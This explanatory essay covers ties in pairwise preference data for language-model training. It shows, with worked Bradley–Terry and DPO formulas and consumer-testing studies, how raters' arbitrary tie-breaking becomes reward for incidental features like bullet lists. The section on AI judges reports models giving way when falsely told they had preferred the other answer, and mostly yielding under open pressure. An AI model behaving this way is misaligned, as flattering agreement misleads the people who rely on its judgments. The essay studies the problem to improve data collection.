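# Ties in pairwise preference data: how forced choices between equally good answers become rewards for incidental features

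## What a forced comparison records and how it becomes a reward

Preference data are records of which of two answers somebody judged better. Language model developers collect many of these records and train models on them, mostly to improve qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness or tone. Each record, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the one judged better. A rater, usually a paid contractor, supplies the label.

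Suppose the prompt is "What should I check before buying a used bicycle?" Answer A is a bulleted list: cracks in the frame, worn brake pads, a stretched chain and wobbly wheels. Answer B names the same four things in two sentences of prose. Both are correct, clear and about equally long. Some readers find lists easier to scan, but assume that this makes no difference with four short items. The rater is told to pick the more helpful answer and has two buttons, one for A and one for B. This is a forced choice because she cannot answer "equal". She clicks A, and the dataset records A as the preferred answer.

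### From the label to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first procedure to use such rows on a large scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

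*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking was then split into pairs, giving six pairs for a batch of four and 36 for a batch of nine. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. The two answers in a pair often come from the same model, so they can easily be similar. Answers from different models can be similar too. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference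 Data* includes a screenshot of two beta versions of ChatGPT giving very similar answers.

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. Raters never supply such numbers. They only pick winners, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. The model assumes that

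P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The model has no outcome for "equal", though statisticians have long had versions that include one.

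Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Suppose the reward model gives the bulleted answer 1.2 and the prose answer 0.4. The difference, 0.8, is the reward margin, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that raters pick the bulleted answer 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the bulleted answer is labeled the winner and 1.17 if the prose answer is. The predictions and losses depend only on the margin, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results.

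Before the reward model has learned anything about layout, it scores the two answers equally. It predicts 50%, and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer won. The rater clicked A, so training pushes r_A up and r_B down. The strength of the push on the margin is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, which is 0.5 here. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 3, it is about 0.05. A label on two equal answers therefore pushes about ten times as hard as a label on an obviously unequal pair that the model has already learned. Because A and B have the same content, the reward model can only open a gap between them by scoring something in which they differ, such as the bullets. One row moves a large network very little, and a row in which another rater picked the prose would push the other way.

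### From the score to the model's answers

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π gives to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under π_ref, and average this over the policy's own answers. The KL coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for drifting, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02.

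The penalty is useful because a reward model is only accurate on answers like those it saw in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a shift towards bullets as for an equally large shift towards correct answers.

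Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the reference model. Solve this for the reward and you get β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when you subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the difference is all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. With A as the winner, the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

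loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] ).

Each fraction is how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. Its logarithm times β serves as the answer's score, so DPO has reward margins too. At the start both fractions are 1, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69, just as for a reward model that scores both answers equally. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the bulleted answer and halves that of the prose one, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

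Both routes start from the same rows, and DPO remains in wide use. According to *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, DPO was a key stage for Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4. Human raters are now only one source of labels. The developers of Jais 2 used a language model as the judge. Part of the data for OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, had no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen3 model's answer is always labelled the winner over a very small one's. Both models might answer an easy question, like the one about the bicycle, perfectly well, and the large model's answer would still be recorded as the winner. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

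### What the label leaves out

The row for the bicycle pair records only "A preferred". It would be the same if B had told the buyer to check only the colour, or if the rater had spent a minute on both answers, given up on deciding, and clicked the button nearer to the mouse.

Some projects collect more than a binary choice and then discard the extra information. Anthropic's interface let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest setting and treated all the others "as binary and of equal weight". OpenAI's ranking screen encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped those ties before training the reward model. Dropping them removes the cases in which a rater admits to seeing little difference, but not those in which a rater sees little difference and reports a firm preference anyway.

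Many such rows seem to survive. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's published data and averaged their margins for each pair. For some pairs the average is barely above zero. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) reprint a few pairs with averages close to zero in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The winning reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the losing reply asks what kind of program the user is looking for, and the average margin is 0.0027. A margin near zero does not prove that two answers are equal, because ten models trained on the same data could all miss the same difference. Still, it is hard to see what the rater could have based the choice on in that case. People also often declare a tie when they are allowed to. *TODO*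 (2024) reports that ties make up 29.4% of a public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models.

A *tie* is a pair whose answers are equally good by the standard in the rater's instructions. The bicycle pair is a tie if the rater is told to choose the more helpful answer, but not if the rater is told to choose the one in plainer prose. In a *near-tie*, one answer is better, but by too little for the rater to detect reliably. For example, B might be slightly vaguer about the chain. In a *strict pair*, one answer is clearly better, as A would be if B left out the brakes.

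The bullets are an *incidental feature*, a property of an answer that doesn't affect its quality for the task. Many papers say "spurious feature" instead. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) gives verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of features that predict raters' choices without tracking quality. It also defines a tie more narrowly, as two answers that match in every feature relevant to quality and differ only in spurious ones. The bicycle pair fits both definitions. The right reward margin for such a pair is zero, and any other margin must come from incidental features.

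*Tie-breaking* is whatever decides the label when quality does not. It is random if it is unrelated to any feature of the answers, and consistent if it favours a particular feature, as when raters who see no difference in quality tend to choose the answer with a list.

### Equal answers and answers that are hard to compare

A third answer, C, might cover the four checks and add a useful fifth, looking up the frame number in a register of stolen bicycles, but take a full page. C would be more complete than A but much slower to read. A rater might be unable to say which is more helpful, yet it would be odd to call them equal.

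A small improvement shows the difference. Suppose A and B are equally good even though A has a typo. Correcting the typo makes A slightly better than B. But the correction doesn't help a rater who can't decide between A and C, because she is still weighing completeness against brevity.

Christiano and colleagues distinguished ties from pairs that raters could not compare. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded an "equally good" verdict as half a win for each clip and excluded pairs that a rater could not compare.

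OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT merged these two situations. When two answers were similarly helpful but "untruthful or harmful in different ways", the rater was to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower and, if that was unclear, mark a tie. A forced choice goes further and records a win for one answer in both situations.

Dataset builders have reason to care which situation produced a label. The choice between A and B contains no information about quality, because the two are equally good. The choice between A and C may contain a lot. If raters keep choosing the short answer, they may be showing how much they value brevity, and a developer may well want the model to learn that. It is correct to train a reward model to score A and B equally, but training it to score A and C equally would teach it something nobody has said, that the benefit of a fifth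 check exactly offsets the burden of an extra page of reading.

### The problem

When a rater has to choose between equally good answers, something other than quality decides the label. It is convenient to assume that this is chance. Liu and colleagues assume that each answer in a tie is equally likely to win, and Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance that the rater responds at random. If so, lists and prose win about equally often on pairs like the bicycle one, and the labels contain no pattern related to layout. If raters instead lean towards the list, which is not a mistake when the answers are equally good, the labels do contain such a pattern. A training method that receives only winners and losers has no way to distinguish it from a pattern in quality, so the reward model scores bullets higher and the policy learns to write them.

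## How raters choose between answers they cannot rank

The assumption that people choose by chance when they see no difference is older than language models. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on consumer product tests, treats the choices of people who cannot tell two products apart as random. The standards organisation ASTM also allows for random choices in its rules for paired preference tests, where a taster under forced choice has to name a sample even if she picks it at random. Psychologists and food scientists have studied what people do in that position, mostly using stockings, groceries and potato chips, because it is easier to offer someone two identical products than to write two different answers that are exactly equally good.

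### Identical goods

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby were shown four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was of the best quality, and why. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Random choices would produce a split this uneven roughly once in 70 tries, so the preference for the right is probably real, but 52 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

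Nobody gave position as a reason. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers had found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They could only guess why people favored the garments on the right. Perhaps shoppers are used to looking around before they choose, and so pass over the items they see early.

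Philosophers still disagree about what the study shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report on. Auditors of preference data don't need to settle that question. The reasons the passersby gave didn't help explain what had decided their choices, and the comments raters write next to their labels may be no more helpful when the answers are tied.

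Other studies of identical goods have found different habits. In *Choices from Identical Options* (1995), Christenfeld looked at supermarket products stocked in several identical rows. With four rows, 71% of purchases came from the middle two, compared with the 50% expected if shoppers had chosen evenly. With three, 52% came from the middle row. People also avoided the ends when they chose a bathroom stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. But when they chose between routes with the same length and number of turns, in mazes, on maps and on walks around a campus, they avoided the middle ones and tended to take the first or the last.

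Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in three Japanese stores and found no preference for the middle. Shoppers took 616 items from four-row displays, exactly half from the middle two rows. They took 181 from the rightmost row and 127 from the leftmost. The preference for the right side was larger in a university cafeteria with three bins of chopsticks, where diners took an average of about 129 pairs from the right-hand bin and 66 from the left.

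It is unclear why California and Japan differ, but an earlier experiment by Nakajima suggests that the hand people use is a large part of the reason. Participants collected items such as scissors and pens from the shelves of a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which steered them, without their knowing, towards using a particular hand. Each shelf held four identical items in a row. Participants who used the right hand took the rightmost item 62% of the time, and those who used the left took the leftmost 63% of the time.

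Position can therefore decide most choices between identical things, but which position people favour depends on the task, the arrangement and even the arm they use. Nakajima and colleagues also list studies of real and simulated shelves that found no left–right effect at all. The preference of passersby for stockings on the right of a table is therefore not enough to predict that raters will favour the answer on the right of a screen. Dataset builders have to check for a position effect on the screen their raters use.

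### Placebo pairs

The question about the stockings implied that one pair was the best. Food scientists have tested what people do when "no preference" is an allowed answer. They serve tasters two samples of the same product, known as a placebo pair, and ask which one they prefer.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran tests of this kind with more than 2,000 consumers. In the potato chip experiments, about 30% of American tasters chose "no preference", whether it was listed first, second or third on the form. The other 70% or so reported preferring one sample to another sample of the same chips. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often. Offering two or three versions of the option instead of one raised its share to as much as 60%. An earlier study of cigarettes had found that 40% of people preferred one cigarette, 40% preferred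 the other and 20% preferred neither, but Jeon and colleagues could not always reproduce this split.

In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) found that a majority of consumers reported preferences within placebo pairs of orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, as well as chips. The researchers got slightly fewer false preferences when they had people rate each sample separately and inferred the preference from the two ratings. A six-point scale produced the fewest, apparently because two samples are more likely to get the same rating when the scale has fewer points.

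The share of people who report a preference between identical samples depends on the product category, according to Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. Food scientists call the expected share for a category its identicality norm. A new recipe has to produce more preference than this baseline before anyone should believe that consumers care about the change. Christensen and colleagues warn that one proposed test against the norm produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

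People often report a preference between two identical samples, partly because being asked which is better suggests that there is a difference to find. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Researchers can exclude the tasters who respond to them by discarding everyone who reports a preference on an identical, or placebo, pair, but this usually leaves just 20–35% of the tasters. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, rewrote the instructions and questions to hint at the opposite, and could keep 80–90%. Instructions that strong might also persuade some people to hide a real preference, but so large a change suggests that many of the usual preferences are responses to what the tester seems to want. A milder change also helps. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, found that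 fewer consumers avoided "no preference" when the options were about buying a product instead of liking it. Survey researchers see a similar habit in people who offer opinions on subjects they have never thought about.

Food is an imperfect stand-in for text. Two handfuls of chips from one bag are never quite the same, so some tasters may have noticed a real difference. A rater would spot the same answer shown twice, so the nearest equivalent in text is a pair of answers that match in quality but differ in wording or layout, like the bulleted and prose answers about the used bicycle. The visible difference in such a pair should, if anything, make it easier to report a preference. If raters did behave like the American chip tasters, they would press an "equal" button for about three ties in ten, and the other seven would enter the dataset as preferences.

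### When the difference is real but small

Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, tested products that were closer to a tie. They gave 90 consumers two fruit drinks, one with 7% sugar and one with 8%, and two kinds of potato chips, one of them lightly salted. Each person compared both pairs in three test formats. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any format. Some of those who did could tell the samples apart, so choosing it did not always mean that a taster had noticed no difference.

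Many individuals favoured one drink in one format and the other drink in the next, including people who had been consistent within a single format. In the totals, however, the sweeter drink and the saltier chips led in every format. The lead was small, and in preliminary results from an earlier abstract by Lam and colleagues (2015), it was statistically significant in only two of the six comparisons.

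A good deal of chance in each person's choice, combined with a weak lean that most people share, would explain this pattern. The lean may well be legitimate here, since a sweeter drink can taste better. But if raters of AI answers shared a weak liking for bullet points, any one rater's choices on tied pairs would look erratic, and the lean would become visible only when many such choices were added up.

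### Swapped choices between AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's published preference data. Participants picked the better answer in each pair. In half of the trials, they then explained their choice in writing on a page that showed only the chosen answer. In four trials per person, that page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that described it as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

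One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant picked the answer that explained the link to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same participant defended the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

People often fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for the one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment in a supermarket with two varieties of jam and two of tea. Their jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could turn a jar over and serve the rejected variety as the chosen one. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

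Participants in Wu's study who did not notice a swap may still have cared which answer won and had a good reason for their choice. Missing a swap is largely a failure of memory. To catch it, a participant has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts she picked while seeing only one of them, and then trust her memory over the heading on the screen.

Wu's own data suggest that many participants did have a preference. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the written explanation fitted the answer the participant had originally picked, not the one displayed. One participant praised the answer for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original did. People who remember the merits of the answer they picked presumably cared about them. In 42 cases the explanation fitted the displayed answer, and in 71 it was too vague to fit either. Language models did most of this sorting, with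 manual checks.

In a questionnaire after the task, nine participants described the manipulation even though they had not objected to a single swap. Wu considers the difference between silent and unaware raters unimportant because both corrupt the training data equally. That would be true if annotation platforms swapped answers after the click, but ordinary platforms record the original choice, which the experiment left intact. The unnoticed swaps matter as evidence of how weakly people are committed to a choice after making it.

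A test of indifference would show the same people the same pairs again, with the positions reversed, and count how often they changed their minds. Wu leaves repeated testing to future work. The participants' choices matched the labels already in Anthropic's data 56.1% of the time, which over roughly 1,000 choices is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. There could still be a great many pairs on which no shared preference decides the label. But the rate of disagreement doesn't show how many pairs are ties, because raters with firm, opposing preferences also disagree. If half of all raters firmly preferred lists and the other half firmly preferred prose, two raters picked at random would disagree half the time, just as they would if they tossed coins.

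### AI judges

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, each of which judged 200 pairs. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models could still see their first reply and check what they had picked. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, although six models still caught nearly every false statement. Most models gave way far more often under open pressure. When Wu reported the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median rate of giving way was 91%.

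According to Wu, models accepted the false statement more often when their initial preference was weak, which would make preferences between close pairs the most fragile. But Wu's measure of weakness is rough. It counts a preference as weak if it contradicted the human label in the dataset, and a model can contradict that label with great confidence. Contradictions are probably more common on close pairs, so the conclusion may be right, but the experiment does not isolate ties.

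In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 items, half of them with images, in which the options were equivalent, such as the sides of a coin, synonymous instructions, or positions in a grid. They told seven models to choose at random and ran each item 50 times, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the most extreme cases, one option received 97% of the picks, compared with the 25% it would get from an even split among four.

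The averages are less extreme but still far from even. On the English text items, the most-chosen option exceeded its even share by 57 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 23 points for Grok 4 Fast. Choosing at random among four options would produce an excess of about 7 points, because in 50 draws some option always exceeds its even share by chance. The models' choices also varied with language. Of the seven models, Kimi K2.5 was the closest to random on the English text items and the second furthest from it on the Chinese ones.

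Changing the labels on the options did not remove the imbalance, so a preference for the letter A cannot fully explain it. However, Zheng and colleagues note extensive earlier research showing that reordering or relabeling the options changes models' selections. In the items with images, conspicuous shapes and the position of an option also made models' choices less random.

The models could not choose randomly even when explicitly told to, so it is hard to assume that an AI judge is equally likely to pick either of two equal answers. However, choosing at random is a different task from judging which answer is better, and a judge that reasons before it decides might behave differently.

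### Which tie-breakers raters share

Raters within one project may favour the same position when they break ties, because they all use the same screen and most of them use the same hand. The favoured position can reverse from one project to another. Position is also the easiest tie-breaker to separate from the answers. Wu's software, for instance, randomly assigned the answers to positions. A rater who always clicks on the right is then entirely predictable, but her labels on tied pairs don't favour any feature of the answers.

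Shuffling the answers does not remove differences in length and layout, which belong to the answers themselves. Experiments with identical goods cannot test the influence of length, because identical goods do not differ in it. The evidence from preference data is indirect. Wu trained a reward model on Anthropic's unaltered labels as the baseline for an experiment with deliberately flipped labels, and it gave longer answers somewhat higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. But longer answers are sometimes better, and the correlation covers every kind of pair, including pairs of unequal quality. In the swap experiment, a participant praised an answer for its "clear list of steps", although the answer they had actually picked contained no such list. This suggests that people readily name layout as a merit even when it cannot have decided their choice. None of these experiments shows how much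 raters agree about length or bullets when quality is equal.

Familiarity is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence comes from other fields. Nisbett and Wilson recount an experiment in which Wilson played tone sequences through an audio channel that listeners were ignoring. Afterwards the listeners could not tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones more. In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications*, 208 consumers tasted a fermented milk product as a reference and then two more samples, one of which matched it. They tended to prefer the sample they thought was the reference. Their preferences leaned the same way because they had all started from a reference. Raters of AI answers have no common reference sample, but they have all read a great deal of ordinary prose and may well agree on which phrasing sounds normal. Language model researchers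 call a preference for such phrasing typicality bias. Like a preference for length, it depends on the answer itself, so shuffling the positions of the answers would not remove it.

Chance accounts for choices a rater would make differently on another occasion, as many of Lam and colleagues' consumers did when the test format changed. Raters do not share these variations. But what counts as chance depends on who does the rating. In a large team, other people's quirks will mostly offset one person's fondness for semicolons. If a single language model labels the whole dataset, its quirks apply to every tied pair and become consistent tie-breakers.

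## When arbitrary choices cancel out and when they become reward

Whether tie-breaking affects a reward model depends mainly on how many ties are between answers that differ in a given feature, and on the share of those ties in which the labeler picks the answer with more of it. A reward model with a single incidental feature is enough to show why.

### The weight of a bulleted list

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by its quality and adds a fixed bonus, w, if the answer contains a bulleted list. In a tie where only one answer has a list, like the bicycle pair, quality is equal, so the reward margin in favour of the list is w. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that the answer with the list wins with probability σ(w).

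Let p be the share of these ties that the list actually wins. The average loss over them is

loss = −p · log σ(w) − (1 − p) · log σ(−w).

The slope of this loss is σ(w) − p. Training raises w while the predicted share is below the actual share, lowers it while the predicted share is above, and settles where the two agree. Solving σ(w) = p gives

w = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The weight is zero if lists win half of the ties, 0.41 if they win 60%, 0.85 if they win 70%, and 2.20 if they win 90%. If they win fewer than half, the weight is negative and lists lose points.

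Real reward models respond to many features, but the same reasoning applies. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A neural network's score is also a weighted sum if you treat the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features, which is how Shen and colleagues apply the theory to language models. DPO fits its own reward margins with the same loss.

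### Random tie-breaking with plenty of data

If raters who see no difference in quality choose at random, the list's share over 10,000 ties will nearly always lie between 49% and 51%, which puts the weight between −0.04 and 0.04. More ties bring it closer to zero. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the general theorem that, for a fixed set of answers, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows, provided that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Random choices between equal answers follow this model, because σ(0) is one half, so the method does not need to treat them as errors.

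The best defence of forced choice is that if raters' arbitrary choices are unrelated to any feature, a project with enough data can get the right scores without an "equal" button. The arbitrary choices can even help. When lists and prose win ties equally often, those ties keep the weight of lists near zero, which counteracts the effect of any tendency for lists to accompany better answers in the strict pairs.

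Arbitrary choices can cancel out even if individual raters don't choose randomly. If half of them always break ties in favour of lists and the other half always favour prose, lists win 50% of ties and the weight is zero. But then the number of raters matters more than the number of labels. In a team of 40, about as many contractors as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, suppose each person always breaks ties the same way and is equally likely to favour lists or prose. The team's overall share would typically differ from 50% by about eight percentage points. A 58% share gives a weight of 0.32, and a million more labels from the same 40 people would not bring it closer to zero. Real raters are surely less rigid, so the effect would be smaller, but a developer who counts labels will still overestimate how much the quirks have averaged out.

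### Random tie-breaking with little data

Chance always leaves some imbalance, and its likely size can be calculated with a formula that Shen and colleagues use. If p is the probability that a rater picks the first answer, each label adds p(1 − p), times the square of the difference in the feature, to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a weight. The weight's standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. When raters choose at random, p is 0.5, so each tie between answers that differ by 1 in the feature adds 0.25. The standard error after n such ties is 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 ties.

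An error of 0.2 in the weight of one feature would hardly matter, but two answers can differ in many ways, including semicolons, exclamation marks, opening words and the choice between "purchase" and "buy". Suppose there are 1,000 such features, all irrelevant to quality, and the answers differ in each feature in a separate set of 100 ties. If raters choose at random, about 950 of the weights will lie within 0.4 of zero. The largest will be about 0.7 above or below zero, because for some feature, raters will by chance have chosen or rejected the answer that has it in roughly 67 of the 100 ties.

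A weight of 0.7 is enough to cancel a difference in quality that leads two in three raters to choose the better answer. A 67–33 split in 100 fair coin tosses happens less than once in a thousand tries, so developers who looked only at that one feature would also find the result convincing unless they remembered that it came from a thousand tries.

Adding features makes the problem worse only slowly. With a million features instead of a thousand, the largest chance weight would be about 1.0. Adding data helps more, but each feature would have to differ in about 4,700 ties to bring the largest of the 1,000 weights down to 0.1.

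Common features such as length and lists easily reach such numbers in a big dataset, but rare ones do not. In Anthropic's published data, which contain 160,800 training pairs, a phrase that occurs in one answer in 2,000 will appear in about 160 pairs, and only some of those will be ties. Rare features are therefore the most likely to earn a reward by coincidence, and an auditor is least likely to think of checking them.

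If a feature differs in only one tie, p is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the feature an infinite weight in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this problem with one option that has a true reward of 1 and two that have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the best option and the second, but only one between the best option and the third. That one comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third option, and if it does, the fitted model ranks the third option infinitely far above the best one.

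In practice, developers stop training while the weights are still finite. They often stop after one pass through the data, because the reward model's predictions on unseen pairs tend to get worse after that. Zhu and colleagues suggest gradually replacing the recorded labels with the model's own predictions, so that rarely compared options have little influence. A pretrained network also doesn't learn a separate weight for every phrase, since what it learns about one phrase affects its scores for similar ones. All these factors should shrink the chance weights, but they make it hard to tell how many independent features a real reward model has, and so how large its biggest chance weight is likely to be.

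Older experiments with simulated robots show that a small coincidence in the training data can lead a reward model to reward the wrong behavior. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated preferences from a known reward instead of asking people. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on its distance from the target and the effort it used. In the training data, high speed went with high reward slightly more often than not. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and an arm trained on that reward folded itself up and spun. It succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward, even though the reward model had ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly. Performance fell almost steadily as the researchers left more irrelevant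 measurements, such as joint angles, in the input.

This happened with 52,326 preference pairs, but they probably contained only 324 independent examples of how speed related to success, because 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs of the robot can form. The same caution applies to the pairs that OpenAI split from its contractors' rankings, because a chance link between quality and semicolons in nine answers would recur across many of the 36 pairs they form.

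The spurious link in the robot task came from the runs themselves, which mostly differed in quality, so that experiment did not test tie-breaking. In a closer test, Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model and so chooses almost at random when two runs are nearly equal. The reward model trained on this rater's choices had equal or higher test accuracy than one trained on the choices of a rater who always picked the better run, but the resulting robot performed much worse. Random choices on close pairs can therefore do harm when data are limited, and accuracy on unseen pairs may not reveal it.

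### Consistent tie-breaking

Now suppose that raters prefer lists, so that lists win 70% of the ties. The weight is then 0.85. More data cannot remove this weight, because it correctly summarizes how the raters choose. The table shows the range in which the fitted weight would fall 95% of the time.

| Tie-breaking | 100 ties | 10,000 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Random (lists win 50%) | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
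| Consistent (lists win 70%) | 0.42 to 1.27 | 0.80 to 0.89 |

Collecting 100 times as many labels removes the accidental weights but makes the consistent one more certain. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

A consistent leaning also doesn't show up as a poor fit. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives a test of whether any set of scores can reproduce raters' choices exactly. The test converts each win rate to ln(p/(1 − p)), as above. For any three answers, the value for A against B plus the value for B against C must equal the value for A against C, and the same must hold for longer chains. A shared liking for familiar formats or concise answers can pass this test perfectly, because it adds a fixed amount to each answer's score in every comparison. Xing also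 applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that 4.2% of the variation was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, somewhat more than the 2.5% expected by chance. A shared liking for lists would be part of the remaining 95.8%, mixed in with real differences in quality.

### How a trivial leaning gets a large weight

Raters may hardly care about lists, even though a weight of 0.85 suggests that they care a fair amount. Someone offered a crisp banknote or a crumpled one of the same value might take the crisp one every time, because the notes differ in no other way, and still refuse to pay a penny extra for it.

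The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer a feature from how consistently they choose it. This works when each feature counts for the same amount in every comparison. It fails if raters judge the content first and consider layout only when the content is equally good. In those ties, a very slight preference for lists decides the choice. If every rater shares that preference, lists win every tie and the formula gives them an infinite weight. Yet the same raters ignore lists in strict pairs, where one answer has better content.

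The strict pairs correct this mistake only weakly, even though they show that raters won't accept a worse answer for the sake of a list. In a hypothetical dataset, half the pairs are ties and half are strict, and exactly one answer in every pair has a list. Lists win 70% of the ties. In the strict pairs, raters choose the better answer 95% of the time, whether or not it has the list. Fitting one weight for quality and one for lists to all the pairs gives lists a weight of 0.71, not much less than the 0.85 from the ties alone. The fitted model predicts that the better answer wins 98% of the time when it has the list and 92% when it doesn't, but the true figure is 95% in both cases. If only a tenth of the pairs are ties, lists still get a weight of 0.30.

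A larger network would not remove this compromise, because a reward model scores each answer separately and so cannot add points for a list only when the other answer is equally good.

The strict pairs have so little influence because their outcomes are nearly certain. In the formula for Fisher information, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when each answer is equally likely to win and 0.0475 when one wins 95% of the time. One label on an evenly split pair therefore provides about as much information about the weight of lists as five labels on a 95% pair. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a nearly certain outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill.

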